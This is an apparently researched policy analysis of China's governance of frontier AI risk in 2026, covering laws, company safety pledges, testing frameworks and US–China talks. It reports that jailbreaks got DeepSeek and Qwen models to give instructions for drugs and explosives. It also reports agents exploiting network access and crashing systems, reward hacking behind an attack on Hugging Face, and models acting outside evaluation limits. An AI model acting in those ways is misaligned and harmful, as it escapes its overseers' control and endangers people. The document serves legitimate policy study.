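Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the internet regulator's technical centre, has admitted that the testing system is incomplete. He told CCTV that China urgently needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and tests of how strong models' safeguards are. The admission is useful evidence because an official who only wanted to advertise the framework would have had no reason to make it.

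### What developers must do by law

The framework itself places no legal obligations on Chinese developers. The table separates such guidance from binding rules and from rules that may become binding.

| Document | Status in September 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI, 2023 | Binding | Public AI services, including assessments before launch and official inspection of training data and algorithms |
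| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Policy from three government bodies | "Operational loss of control", and the ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour |
| National standard on agent safety | Mandatory once adopted, still in drafting | Safety of AI agents |
| TC260 practice guides on agents | Guidance; one published in July, another out for consultation | Secure use and secure development of agents |
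| TC260 framework 3.0 | Guidance | The full range of AI risks |

The Chinese technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that most binding duties depend on whether a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. This works well for political content, which does no harm until somebody sees it, but badly for some catastrophic risks. For example, if a laboratory used an unreleased model to design its successor, this recursive self-improvement would happen inside the company, before the public launch that triggers most of the duties. Zhao also said that releasing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a public service, so a developer could release a dangerous open model without triggering the main rules.

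The rules for agents address the danger more directly. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters, reports that the internet regulator, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued the May policy. The policy says users should keep the final decision over what an agent does. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said the mandatory standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

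The order of these steps suggests that guidance in China can become law. The committee adopted its principle on loss of control in September 2025, three government bodies applied it to AI agents eight months later, and work on a mandatory standard had begun by September 2026. But later documents can also omit risks that earlier ones included. In 2024, the first draft of a national standard left out the long-term risks in the technical document it was based on.

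Broader legislation has moved more slowly. The State Council included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added an article on AI. It contains a pledge to improve risk monitoring and supervision but no requirement that developers test for any particular dangerous ability.

Emergency planning is harder to judge. Seventeen months after Xi called for warning and emergency systems, the framework's drafters still described them as systems for China to build. Chen's essay, according to HK01's summary, called for a platform to supervise AI safety. A detailed plan for shutting down a runaway model would be good evidence of concern, since officials have little reason to prepare for an event they consider unrealistic.

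The Foreign Ministry also pointed to guidance when a reporter asked on 15 September 2026 how China assessed the risk that someone might use AI to make biological weapons. According to 钛媒体, spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was improving its laws and policies, and mentioned the framework released the day before. He did not name a law or a test that dealt with such weapons.

### Inspection and enforcement

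Chinese regulators can examine a company's training data and algorithms, but the law does not give independent evaluators a continuing role inside a laboratory while it trains a model. Zhao contrasts this with Amodei's proposal, under which outsiders would have the same access as employees and could check whether a model had crossed an agreed danger threshold. According to Outlook India, China has not proposed anything similar.

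State inspectors could still catch a dangerous model if they looked for the right abilities, which matters more than how many documents they can demand. Zhao describes their powers but cites no case in which they delayed or blocked a model because it could deceive its evaluators or help to make a weapon. A single public case would be better evidence for the concern reading than another edition of the framework, because the company would lose money and the state would have to explain its decision.

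Foreign governments would learn little from the present arrangement even if it worked. Chinese inspectors report to Chinese authorities, who might handle a frightening result responsibly without telling anyone abroad. This secrecy fits the political-control reading, but many governments treat their most sensitive technology the same way.

### The same measures in the United States

The United States has a stronger national testing body than CnAISDA, but its federal government also relies on companies to volunteer. Trump cancelled the previous administration's main order on AI in January 2025, and the head of the American safety institute resigned soon after. That June, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though Singer and colleagues say it kept many of its main functions. AI Governance Weekly (2026) reported that in August 2026 the White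 House finalised a voluntary programme for testing advanced models before release and invited Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to join.

Amodei's plan for evaluators inside laboratories was also a proposal, and no American regulation required it. OhmyNews notes that, without uniform federal rules, states such as California have passed their own laws and company policies fill some of the remaining gaps.

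An American developer can decline the White House's tests, while a Chinese developer must register a public chatbot. But Chinese registration doesn't require testing whether the chatbot will help with biological weapons, a danger the American institute has examined. Voluntary guidance is no more proof that Beijing is indifferent to catastrophe than voluntary testing is proof that Washington is.

The comparison is less favourable to China in one respect, because its government can impose detailed tests on every major developer when it wants to, as it did with its content rules, without first winning over a hostile legislature. Its failure to require similar tests for weapons or deception is therefore more likely to reflect its priorities. The best alternative explanation is a lack of expertise, and Wang Zhiwei's admission about missing tests gives this some support.

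### What these choices suggest about motive

The influence reading explains CnAISDA best. A government that wanted a seat at international meetings needed a body with respected scientists, an English website and official approval, and CnAISDA had all three. The body did not need a testing budget for this purpose. Leaders who feared an accident in a Chinese laboratory would have had good reason to provide one, although they could have funded CnAISDA's members instead.

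Influence explains the planned standard on agents less well. Foreign governments might admire the world's first mandatory standard, but Chinese companies would have to comply with it, and Beijing had already won 38 signatories for WAICO without one. The reading that China wants to slow its rivals explains the standard even less well, because the standard would burden Chinese developers without delaying American ones. That reading better fits the lack of binding limits on training, which leaves Chinese companies free to catch up.

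Both the concern reading and the political-control reading can explain the standard. An identity for every agent, a record of its permissions and human approval for risky actions would help engineers stop a runaway system and help police find out who had used an agent to spread leaflets. The final text could show which reading fits better. If it requires developers to test whether an agent hides its abilities or resists shutdown, fear of losing control is the more likely motive. If it covers only identity, data leaks and forbidden content, it will extend China's existing system of supervision to a new product.

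## What Chinese developers and laboratories do about frontier risk

Chinese law doesn't require developers to test their models for the most dangerous abilities, so much depends on what they do voluntarily. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* summarises an interview with Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI governance at the China University of Political Science and Law. According to the summary, frontier regulation in China relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government."

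Most of China's leading developers have promised rigorous safety tests, and a state-backed laboratory has published a detailed method for them. But the companies have released few results, and outsiders have often found it easy to get past the safeguards on Chinese models.

### What the companies promised

The 17 companies that signed the AIIA commitments in December 2024 include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, MiniMax, 01.AI, iFlytek and Z.AI, which then traded as Zhipu. According to Concordia AI, they promised to:

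- give resources to dedicated safety teams
- test models rigorously, for example by red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses
- strengthen data security
- make AI software and hardware more secure
- be more transparent and allow outside oversight
- advance research on frontier safety, particularly for AI agents and robots

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank, then asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on what they were doing. It asked for details of their safety teams and test data, and referred them to the risk policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. This suggests CAICT wanted more than signatures, though it had no penalty for companies that ignored the deadline.

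The pledges resemble the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the May 2024 Seoul summit, which three Chinese firms signed. Both include commitments to transparency and safety research, but the Seoul text puts more emphasis on thresholds, which are limits a developer sets in advance on how much risk is acceptable. Thresholds are harder to fudge because outsiders can see whether a company has published them. In autumn 2025, AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. Compliance was also patchy in other countries.

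When companies renewed the AIIA pledges under CnAISDA's name in July 2025, they slightly expanded the commitments on international cooperation and frontier risks. They promised to look more closely at how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) interprets as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. DeepSeek signed the first version but not the second, and we don't know why. Signing would have required almost nothing of it, so its absence suggests a lack of interest in such pledges, but not necessarily in safety.

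By the end of 2025, at least 12 companies worldwide had published frontier safety frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Z.AI (a Seoul signatory), Alibaba and DeepSeek still had none when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out the following July.

### Yellow lines and red lines

Chinese companies could have adopted the framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 as an example for developers. Its main idea comes from a December 2024 paper, *Towards AI-45° Law*, which proposed that developers set a "yellow line" as an early warning before any "red line" of unacceptable danger. Models below the yellow line would need only basic tests. The "45°" stands for the principle that safety should improve at the same rate as capability.

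The 2025 framework applies these lines to particular dangers. One biological red line, for example, is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Testers check for this ability partly by asking models questions about hazardous biology and laboratory work. Good answers show that a model has relevant knowledge, but not whether it could help an amateur produce a pathogen.

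A second edition followed. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Concordia and Z.AI wrote together, adapted that edition's lines to models whose weights anyone can download. The table compares what a developer should do in each zone.

| Zone | Model that stays on the developer's servers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Green: below the yellow line | Release it with standard safeguards and keep monitoring it | Release the weights, provided that even maliciously altered copies would pose an acceptable risk |
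| Yellow: past the early warning | Add safeguards and oversight, such as customer checks and filters | Release it in stages, limit access to approved users, or offer it only online while testers assess the weights |
| Red: past the unacceptable threshold | Restrict or suspend development or release | Suspend release; if the weights are already public, other companies and users must try to limit the harm |

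Open-weight models need stricter testing because an attacker can retrain them. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to measure what a well-resourced attacker could get out of a model, not just how it behaves at release. They cite research in which a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training. In other experiments, training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored knowledge it had supposedly "unlearned". The protection lasts longer if developers remove dangerous material before training, but a user can still supply the missing information later.

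The authors leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases it. They promise to add it if evidence appears. The omission is still a weakness, because a developer can't switch off copies of a misbehaving model on other people's servers as it could on its own.

Tse and colleagues also recommend lighter checks for models well below the best closed ones. Since the strongest closed models are American, a Chinese developer that stays far enough behind would face lighter checks. They acknowledge part of this problem, warning that small increases in risk can add up over several releases, even when each release looks acceptable.

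### GLM-5.3 and the cost of waiting

The best example of a Chinese developer holding back a model is Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 in 2026, for which the company cited the risk of misuse. Z.AI first let approved security partners test the model, then widened online access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

Z.AI's delay is better evidence of concern than a signature on a pledge, because a company that competes by giving its models away loses something when it delays them. But Z.AI helped write the account of its own restraint. The delay may also have helped the company commercially, since it let Z.AI sell online access before rivals could run the model themselves.

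Other firms have taken smaller steps. Headlines in the October 2026 issue of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* mention a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on cyber offence for Kimi, Moonshot AI's model family.

Politics may influence release decisions as much as risk does. Alibaba had kept Qwen-3.7 closed, but on 19 July 2026 it announced that Qwen-3.8 would be open, according to *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Xi had endorsed "open source and openness" two days earlier. A company that planned to keep its best model closed for safety would have had to do so just after Xi praised openness, though the timing doesn't prove that Alibaba was following his lead.

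### What Chinese testers found

Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models against its own risk thresholds in July 2025. The study covered more than 20 models from Chinese and Western developers, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. The laboratory used Inspect, evaluation software from Britain's AI Security Institute. It examined seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

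*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that no model crossed a red line, and that none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

This was the study behind Jack Clark's claim, in his newsletter Import AI, that China cares about the same safety risks. It shows that researchers at a state-backed laboratory look for the same dangers as their Western colleagues, with some of the same tools. As Colville's criticism implied, it can't show that officials share their priorities. The reassuring results on cyber offence are also out of date, because the tests took place nine months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos.

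Concordia AI's monitoring platform began with 15 developers worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and covered cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, according to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. In May 2026 Concordia AI said that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control was stagnating. By August the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. These trends cover both Chinese and foreign models.

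Concordia also advises the industry it monitors and has written frameworks with Shanghai AI Laboratory and Z.AI, so its criticism of Chinese developers is more persuasive than its praise.

CAICT, which collected the company pledges, has also published unflattering results. It tested coding models and concluded that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. CAICT later expanded its safety benchmark to include frontier risks, according to *AI Safety in China #26*.

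### What outsiders found

DeepSeek has done badly in foreign tests. According to ASPI's summary, Britain's AI Security Institute found in 2026 that users could get past DeepSeek's cybersecurity safeguards simply by asking again. This result concerns how easily people can misuse the models and doesn't show that the models have dangerous aims of their own.

In late 2025 the China Media Project tried an old trick for evading safeguards on DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max. Both models gave instructions for making illegal drugs, explosives and poisons, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*. This took about five minutes, while British government testers had needed up to seven hours to break some other models. OpenAI closed the testers' accounts after a single attempt. The test was informal, but a figure in DeepSeek's own technical papers supports it, showing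 that people could break its model's safeguards up to three times as often as those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek said that an additional "risk control system" solved the problem, but the China Media Project had tested the model on DeepSeek's website, where that system was presumably running.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compares companies more broadly. For its July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The panel included Zeng Yi, one of the Chinese scientists who warn of human extinction. Each developer's overall score is an average of the experts' grades, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0.

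| Company | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.AI | D- (0.88) | C- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | C- | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F | D- |
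| Mistral (France) | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

The three Chinese companies average about 0.7, and the five American-owned ones about 1.8. The Chinese companies do best on current harms, the kinds that Chinese regulators already check for. This category includes results on safety benchmarks and the protection of users' privacy, and Z.AI and Alibaba beat Meta and xAI on it. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities.

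The index partly measures how much a company discloses, so a developer that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing would still get a poor grade. Z.AI answered the institute's questionnaire, but Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't. The index's evidence also predates the framework that Z.AI wrote with Concordia.

### What the companies publish

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31, or 3.6%, had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch, according to *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together.

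The 3.6% figure probably makes the companies look worse than they are. According to the Arabic news site Arab48, SemiAnalysis counted different sizes and versions of a model separately and did not apply the main model's results to the others. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies by safety, and stressed that the lack of a published result doesn't prove that no test was run.

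Concordia found that five of ten leading developers reported safety results, which is compatible with SemiAnalysis's finding. Concordia counted any company that published at least one result in a year, whereas SemiAnalysis looked for a result for every model.

DeepSeek shows how hard it is to judge the safety work that developers do in private. The company says in a public document on how it trains its models that it runs safety evaluations, attacks its own models to find weaknesses, and is developing internal systems to manage risk. The document gives no results that a reader could match to a particular model. We have DeepSeek's word that the tests exist, but we can't tell whether they cover weapons or deception, or whether a bad result has ever delayed a release.

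Chinese developers' technical papers reveal more about some of the underlying problems. Alex Colville, formerly of the China Media Project and now at ASPI, searched them for incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that developers describe agents that exploited network access and sometimes crashed internal systems. None admits that an agent broke out of a properly secured test environment or damaged another organisation's systems.

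The papers also discuss reward hacking, in which an AI system finds an unintended way to score well on a task. OpenAI identified it as a main cause of the Hugging Face attack. In June 2026 researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team called it "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective." Engineers at Chinese companies understand this problem, but they would study it even if they did not fear catastrophe, because an agent that cheats on its tasks is also a bad product.

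Chinese research on frontier safety is also growing. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the subject over the six months before May 2024, including work on removing dangerous knowledge from models, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for "power-seeking". The Korea Times, citing the 2026 edition, reported that monthly output had risen by about 60%. This is good evidence that more researchers are working on frontier safety, but much weaker evidence about companies, since universities write many of the papers. It also doesn't show whether safety's share of all Chinese AI research has grown.

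### What company conduct can show about Beijing's motives

Chinese developers test their chatbots against thousands of questions, many of them political, because regulators require it. They don't have to publish safety results, and by Concordia's count only half of the ten leading developers reported any with a release over the past year. This contrast is some evidence of what the state considers urgent, and it supports the political-control reading. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers likewise thought the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected regulation, and said that leaving the whole strategy for highly advanced AI to the government amounted to "complete passivity".

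State-backed bodies have nonetheless looked for catastrophic risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory's director also chairs the safety working group of TC260, the committee behind the national risk framework, so the laboratory's methods could make their way into official standards. A government that cared only about censorship would have little use for tests of self-replication. The desire for a good reputation abroad might explain why a government would fund them, especially since the laboratory published the results during an international conference in Shanghai, but it doesn't explain why CAICT reported that most of the coding models it tested had inadequate safeguards.

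According to Concordia AI, a CAICT report on AI safety acknowledged that human-level AI could escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority for governance, because CAICT thought it unlikely in the near term. This roughly matches the conduct of the companies, which have done some work on cyber misuse and shown less urgency about runaway systems.

American developers publish more, but also largely by choice. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. No company of any nationality scored above a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

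DeepSeek's silence is poor evidence of what Xi thinks about AI, just as few people would treat Anthropic's safety reports as evidence that President Trump fears it. The comparison is imperfect because Beijing has more power than Washington to make its companies publish test results, or to stop them from doing so. Z.AI used to keep a public list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had discovered, and said all of them were already public. According to Colville, the list then disappeared from the company's website, which now says that future discoveries will appear in state databases. Chinese rules also require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, so the government may know much more about dangerous Chinese models than foreigners do.

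## How Beijing answered the slowdown proposal and the offer of talks in 2026

Other governments want to know what Beijing knows about dangerous Chinese models. In September 2026, the United States proposed a direct channel for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents. Eight days earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for slower development of frontier AI. Beijing rejected the slowdown and accepted the channel. Both answers can be compared with what we would expect under each of the four readings.

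China and the United States had already dealt with AI twice in 2024. The Geneva talks in May stalled, and in November President Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had shown any wish to let a machine make that decision, so the promise probably required little of either. Before 2026, Beijing had accepted a short principle about a danger both countries recognised, but had made little progress in detailed talks on AI risk.

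### Amodei's terms and Beijing's reply

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He wanted developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. But he also wanted tighter limits on China's developers because, as Lim and Kok quote him, a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call to slow down.

In Amodei's view, the two requests belong together because American companies can safely slow down only if nobody overtakes them in the meantime. The more they slow down, the more they need China to be held back. This reasoning made the proposal unattractive in Beijing, where officials could expect every month of American caution to come with a further restriction on Chinese companies.

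Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered on 14 September by complaining of "fearmongering". He was objecting to how the Americans had raised the danger. He didn't deny that the danger existed, since he called for safeguards against it on the same occasion.

A China Daily editorial that day argued that Washington's restrictions were moving from hardware to software because limits on chips and equipment had failed to stop China from building competitive models, according to *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The editorial called the executives' appeal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared it to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

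The charge of coordination is weak, given that Musk had taken Altman's company to court. The complaint about exclusion is stronger, because Amodei had proposed limits on Chinese developers without proposing to give China a say in them. The editorial also endorsed the coming talks with Washington and said the two countries should work together "where neither can manage the consequences alone".

The third TC260 framework came out on the same day and opened with a warning about recursive self-improvement, which Amodei had given as a reason for caution. The committee can't have written the long technical document in reply to his essay, which had appeared only two days earlier. Chinese specialists working under the internet regulator had already decided that this danger deserved attention, so Beijing disagreed with Amodei mainly about the remedy and who would control it.

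### What each reading predicted

The slow-rivals reading seems to predict at least a partial welcome, since American developers were offering to give up some of their lead.

Defenders of this reading have two replies. The first is that a slowdown might have become an international agreement, which would have bound Chinese developers too and kept them in second place. A government that wanted to catch up would therefore have liked a pause only if Americans alone observed it. The second is that Chinese praise could have killed the idea in Washington. Trump was already claiming that China was the only party happy about the campaign against AI, and an endorsement from Beijing would have seemed to prove him right. A government that secretly wanted an American slowdown might therefore have attacked it in public.

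The first reply is reasonable. The second is possible, but it makes the reading very hard to test, because both praise and criticism from Beijing would count in its favour. It is also true only if Chinese officials valued the slowdown enough to hide their approval, and nobody has produced evidence that they did.

On the concern reading, Chinese leaders who feared another accident like the July attack on Hugging Face should also have responded with some kind of welcome when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development. They could have asked the Americans to drop the chip controls and offered to discuss the pace of Chinese development in return. Neither Guo nor the China Daily writers made such a counter-offer.

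This is evidence against the idea that fear of catastrophe dominates Beijing's AI policy. It is much weaker evidence that Chinese leaders have no such fear, because Amodei's terms would have required them to accept lasting inferiority in a technology they consider vital. States have refused such terms before, even over dangers they plainly took seriously. The Soviet Union feared the bomb, but in 1946 it rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it was more afraid of being left without a bomb itself. Under the plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working.

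The other two readings can easily explain the refusal. A government that mainly wants influence would resent rules that others had drafted, which was the point of the editorial's comparison with a club. A government that mainly fears political disorder would see no need to slow down as long as it could supervise what its companies released.

Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst starts with 25% confidence in each of the four readings of Beijing's dominant motive. She thinks a flat refusal was 80% likely under the influence and political-control readings, 50% likely under the concern reading and 30% likely under the slow-rivals reading. On these guesses, the refusal roughly halves her confidence in the slow-rivals reading, to about 13%, but lowers her confidence in the concern reading only slightly, to about 21%. Her confidence in each of the other two rises to about 33%.

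The refusal may be weak evidence of Beijing's sincerity, because nobody with authority over American policy had offered a slowdown. The proposal came from company executives, and Trump had dismissed it the day before Guo spoke, so rejecting it had no more consequence for Beijing than welcoming it would have. Washington has never offered to slow its own developers without tightening chip controls, in exchange for Chinese restraint that both sides could verify. Beijing's response to such an offer would be a better test.

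### From New York to the White House

Beijing had already agreed to talks before Amodei wrote his essay. Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026, but Chow reported that the two governments had announced few details by July. American expectations were low. Welch, in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), wrote that recent engagement between the two countries had produced little but frustration, and that they had different priorities, politics and business models in AI. He still thought the talks could prepare the way for more serious coordination.

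Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the dialogue was now established and that the two sides might meet again in about two months. He also said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

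The Chinese account was friendly but less specific. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive" and placed them within consultations on economic and trade issues. He Lifeng runs China's economic policy, so he was better suited to negotiating tariffs than to discussing how models deceive their testers. The same was true of the US Treasury secretary, so the choice of negotiators doesn't show that Beijing was less serious about AI risk than Washington.

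Xi arrived at the White House four days later. Trump had just posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", apparently meaning without new guardrails. Xi said the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good and keep it under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) saw some openness to boundaries in this remark, and noted that the leaders had never before jointly addressed the warnings from Silicon Valley. But Xi had been using the phrase "under human control" since 2023, and he attached no proposal to it.

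*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, 25 September, the White House released a fact sheet listing a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet again by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Beijing did not immediately comment, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), though Xinhua also announced that the AI talks would continue.

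*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, according to the White House fact sheet, both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. When Xinhua described the leaders' next meeting in English two months later, it still wrote "artificial intelligence". The difference is trivial, but it suggests that the White House sometimes presents a polite gesture from China as a commitment, so American accounts of these agreements should be treated with some care.

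### What the incident channel requires

In September, Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November, Bessent had said that either government should be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its models. But neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 19 November, Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported that the leaders were supposed to settle the details in Shenzhen that day. Neither government seems to have published any details since.

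The summer's incidents show why the missing definition matters. Welch lists several models that had acted outside the intended limits of safety evaluations, including Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If the channel covered every such case, Beijing might have had to warn Washington about Kimi K3, and Washington would have had several warnings to send Beijing. If it covered only incidents that damaged the other country's systems, most of these cases might have gone unreported.

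Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, told Lim and Kok that the channel could become the first US–China mechanism for managing AI crises. He argued that it requires the two governments only to accept that they share some weaknesses, not to trust each other. In his view it would need named contacts, a way to classify incidents, and emergency procedures, so that officials could establish facts and intentions before a crisis grew.

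Earlier direct lines between the two countries have a poor record. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, accepted that a notification system would be easy to achieve but doubted that the two governments would use it well. He also pointed out that the plan leaves out private companies. This is a serious gap, because a developer will usually know about a runaway model before any government does.

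Beijing would have a good reason to use the channel even if it did not fear runaway AI. If an agent built by a Chinese company accidentally got into the control system of an American power station, the Americans might mistake this for a Chinese military attack and retaliate, so Chinese officials would want to explain quickly that it was an accident. Such a call would mostly be evidence that Beijing feared American retaliation. A warning about a failure inside a Chinese laboratory that Americans would never otherwise have discovered would be much better evidence that Beijing feared the technology.

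### Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he hoped the two governments would compare ways to test models before release, and discuss how to keep human judgment "firmly in command" of the technology and prevent misunderstandings between their systems. He added that "we should harbor no illusions" about their differences, The Straits Times reported. This is the most detailed public description of the talks, but it describes American expectations, and Beijing has not published its own.

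Six days later the Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to some advanced chips and servers, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But Xi met Trump three days after the rules appeared and asked for more communication on AI safety.

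In November 2026 Beijing kept the AI talks going despite a new export control. It had reacted differently to earlier provocations. In August 2022 it broke off climate and military talks with Washington after Nancy Pelosi, then the House Speaker, visited Taiwan. Export controls had also made it slow to accept the Biden administration's offer of AI talks. The change suggests that Beijing had come to see more value in the AI talks.

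Beijing may have valued the talks for reasons other than safety. Michelle Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists what else Beijing stood to lose from a quarrel: tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and a trade truce due to expire on 10 January 2027. Xi was also hosting that week's summit of Asia-Pacific leaders and wanted to show he could manage relations with Washington. A government with those interests would have continued the AI talks whatever it thought of AI.

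Trump and Xi took different public positions on AI on 19 November. Speaking to other leaders before he met Xi, Trump called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and rejected global regulation. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had said a day earlier that the lack of global governance was an "enormous risk". Xi told Trump in their hour-long meeting that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

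Trump sounded more agreeable afterwards, telling NBC that he and Xi had discussed AI and agreed that guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). He didn't say what the guardrails would be.

Xi's sentence was also vaguer than some of his earlier ones. In the summer he had called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, according to Daily Sabah. In Shenzhen he met Trump, the leader of the one country whose companies were ahead of China's, but reportedly asked only for communication and coordination. A leader frightened of AI might have pressed for something more definite, or might have judged that Trump, who had just denounced global regulation, would refuse.

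Trump and Xi also issued a declaration with President Vladimir Putin that day. Its reported points cover nuclear risks, reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials, but not AI. As the host, Xi had a chance to add a line on human control, but there is no sign that he tried. Such a line would have meant little, because Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

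### An understanding without a text

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. If he was right, they had gone well beyond the Biden–Xi statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons.

AsiaOne quoted Bessent describing the agreement in at least three ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. The last version would allow a drone to pick its own target if a general had approved the campaign, which the first would not.

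No published text settles which version is right. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, and Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention it. When Bessent said "it says that both sides agree", he may have been referring to an unpublished document or speaking loosely. Xi could have agreed with a general remark about human control that Bessent later presented as a rule for armies.

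The wording matters because a strict rule requiring a person to approve each decision would slow China's commanders. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Liao also warned that under wartime pressure, commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the two countries define which decisions must stay in human hands. An officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute has no time to assess each one, so the approval is only a formality.

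Even if Beijing accepted a strict rule, this would be stronger evidence that it fears war than that it fears runaway AI. It could accept the rule because it feared that an American machine might start a conflict by mistake, a serious danger that doesn't depend on AI systems having aims of their own.

### The November round and the weeks after it

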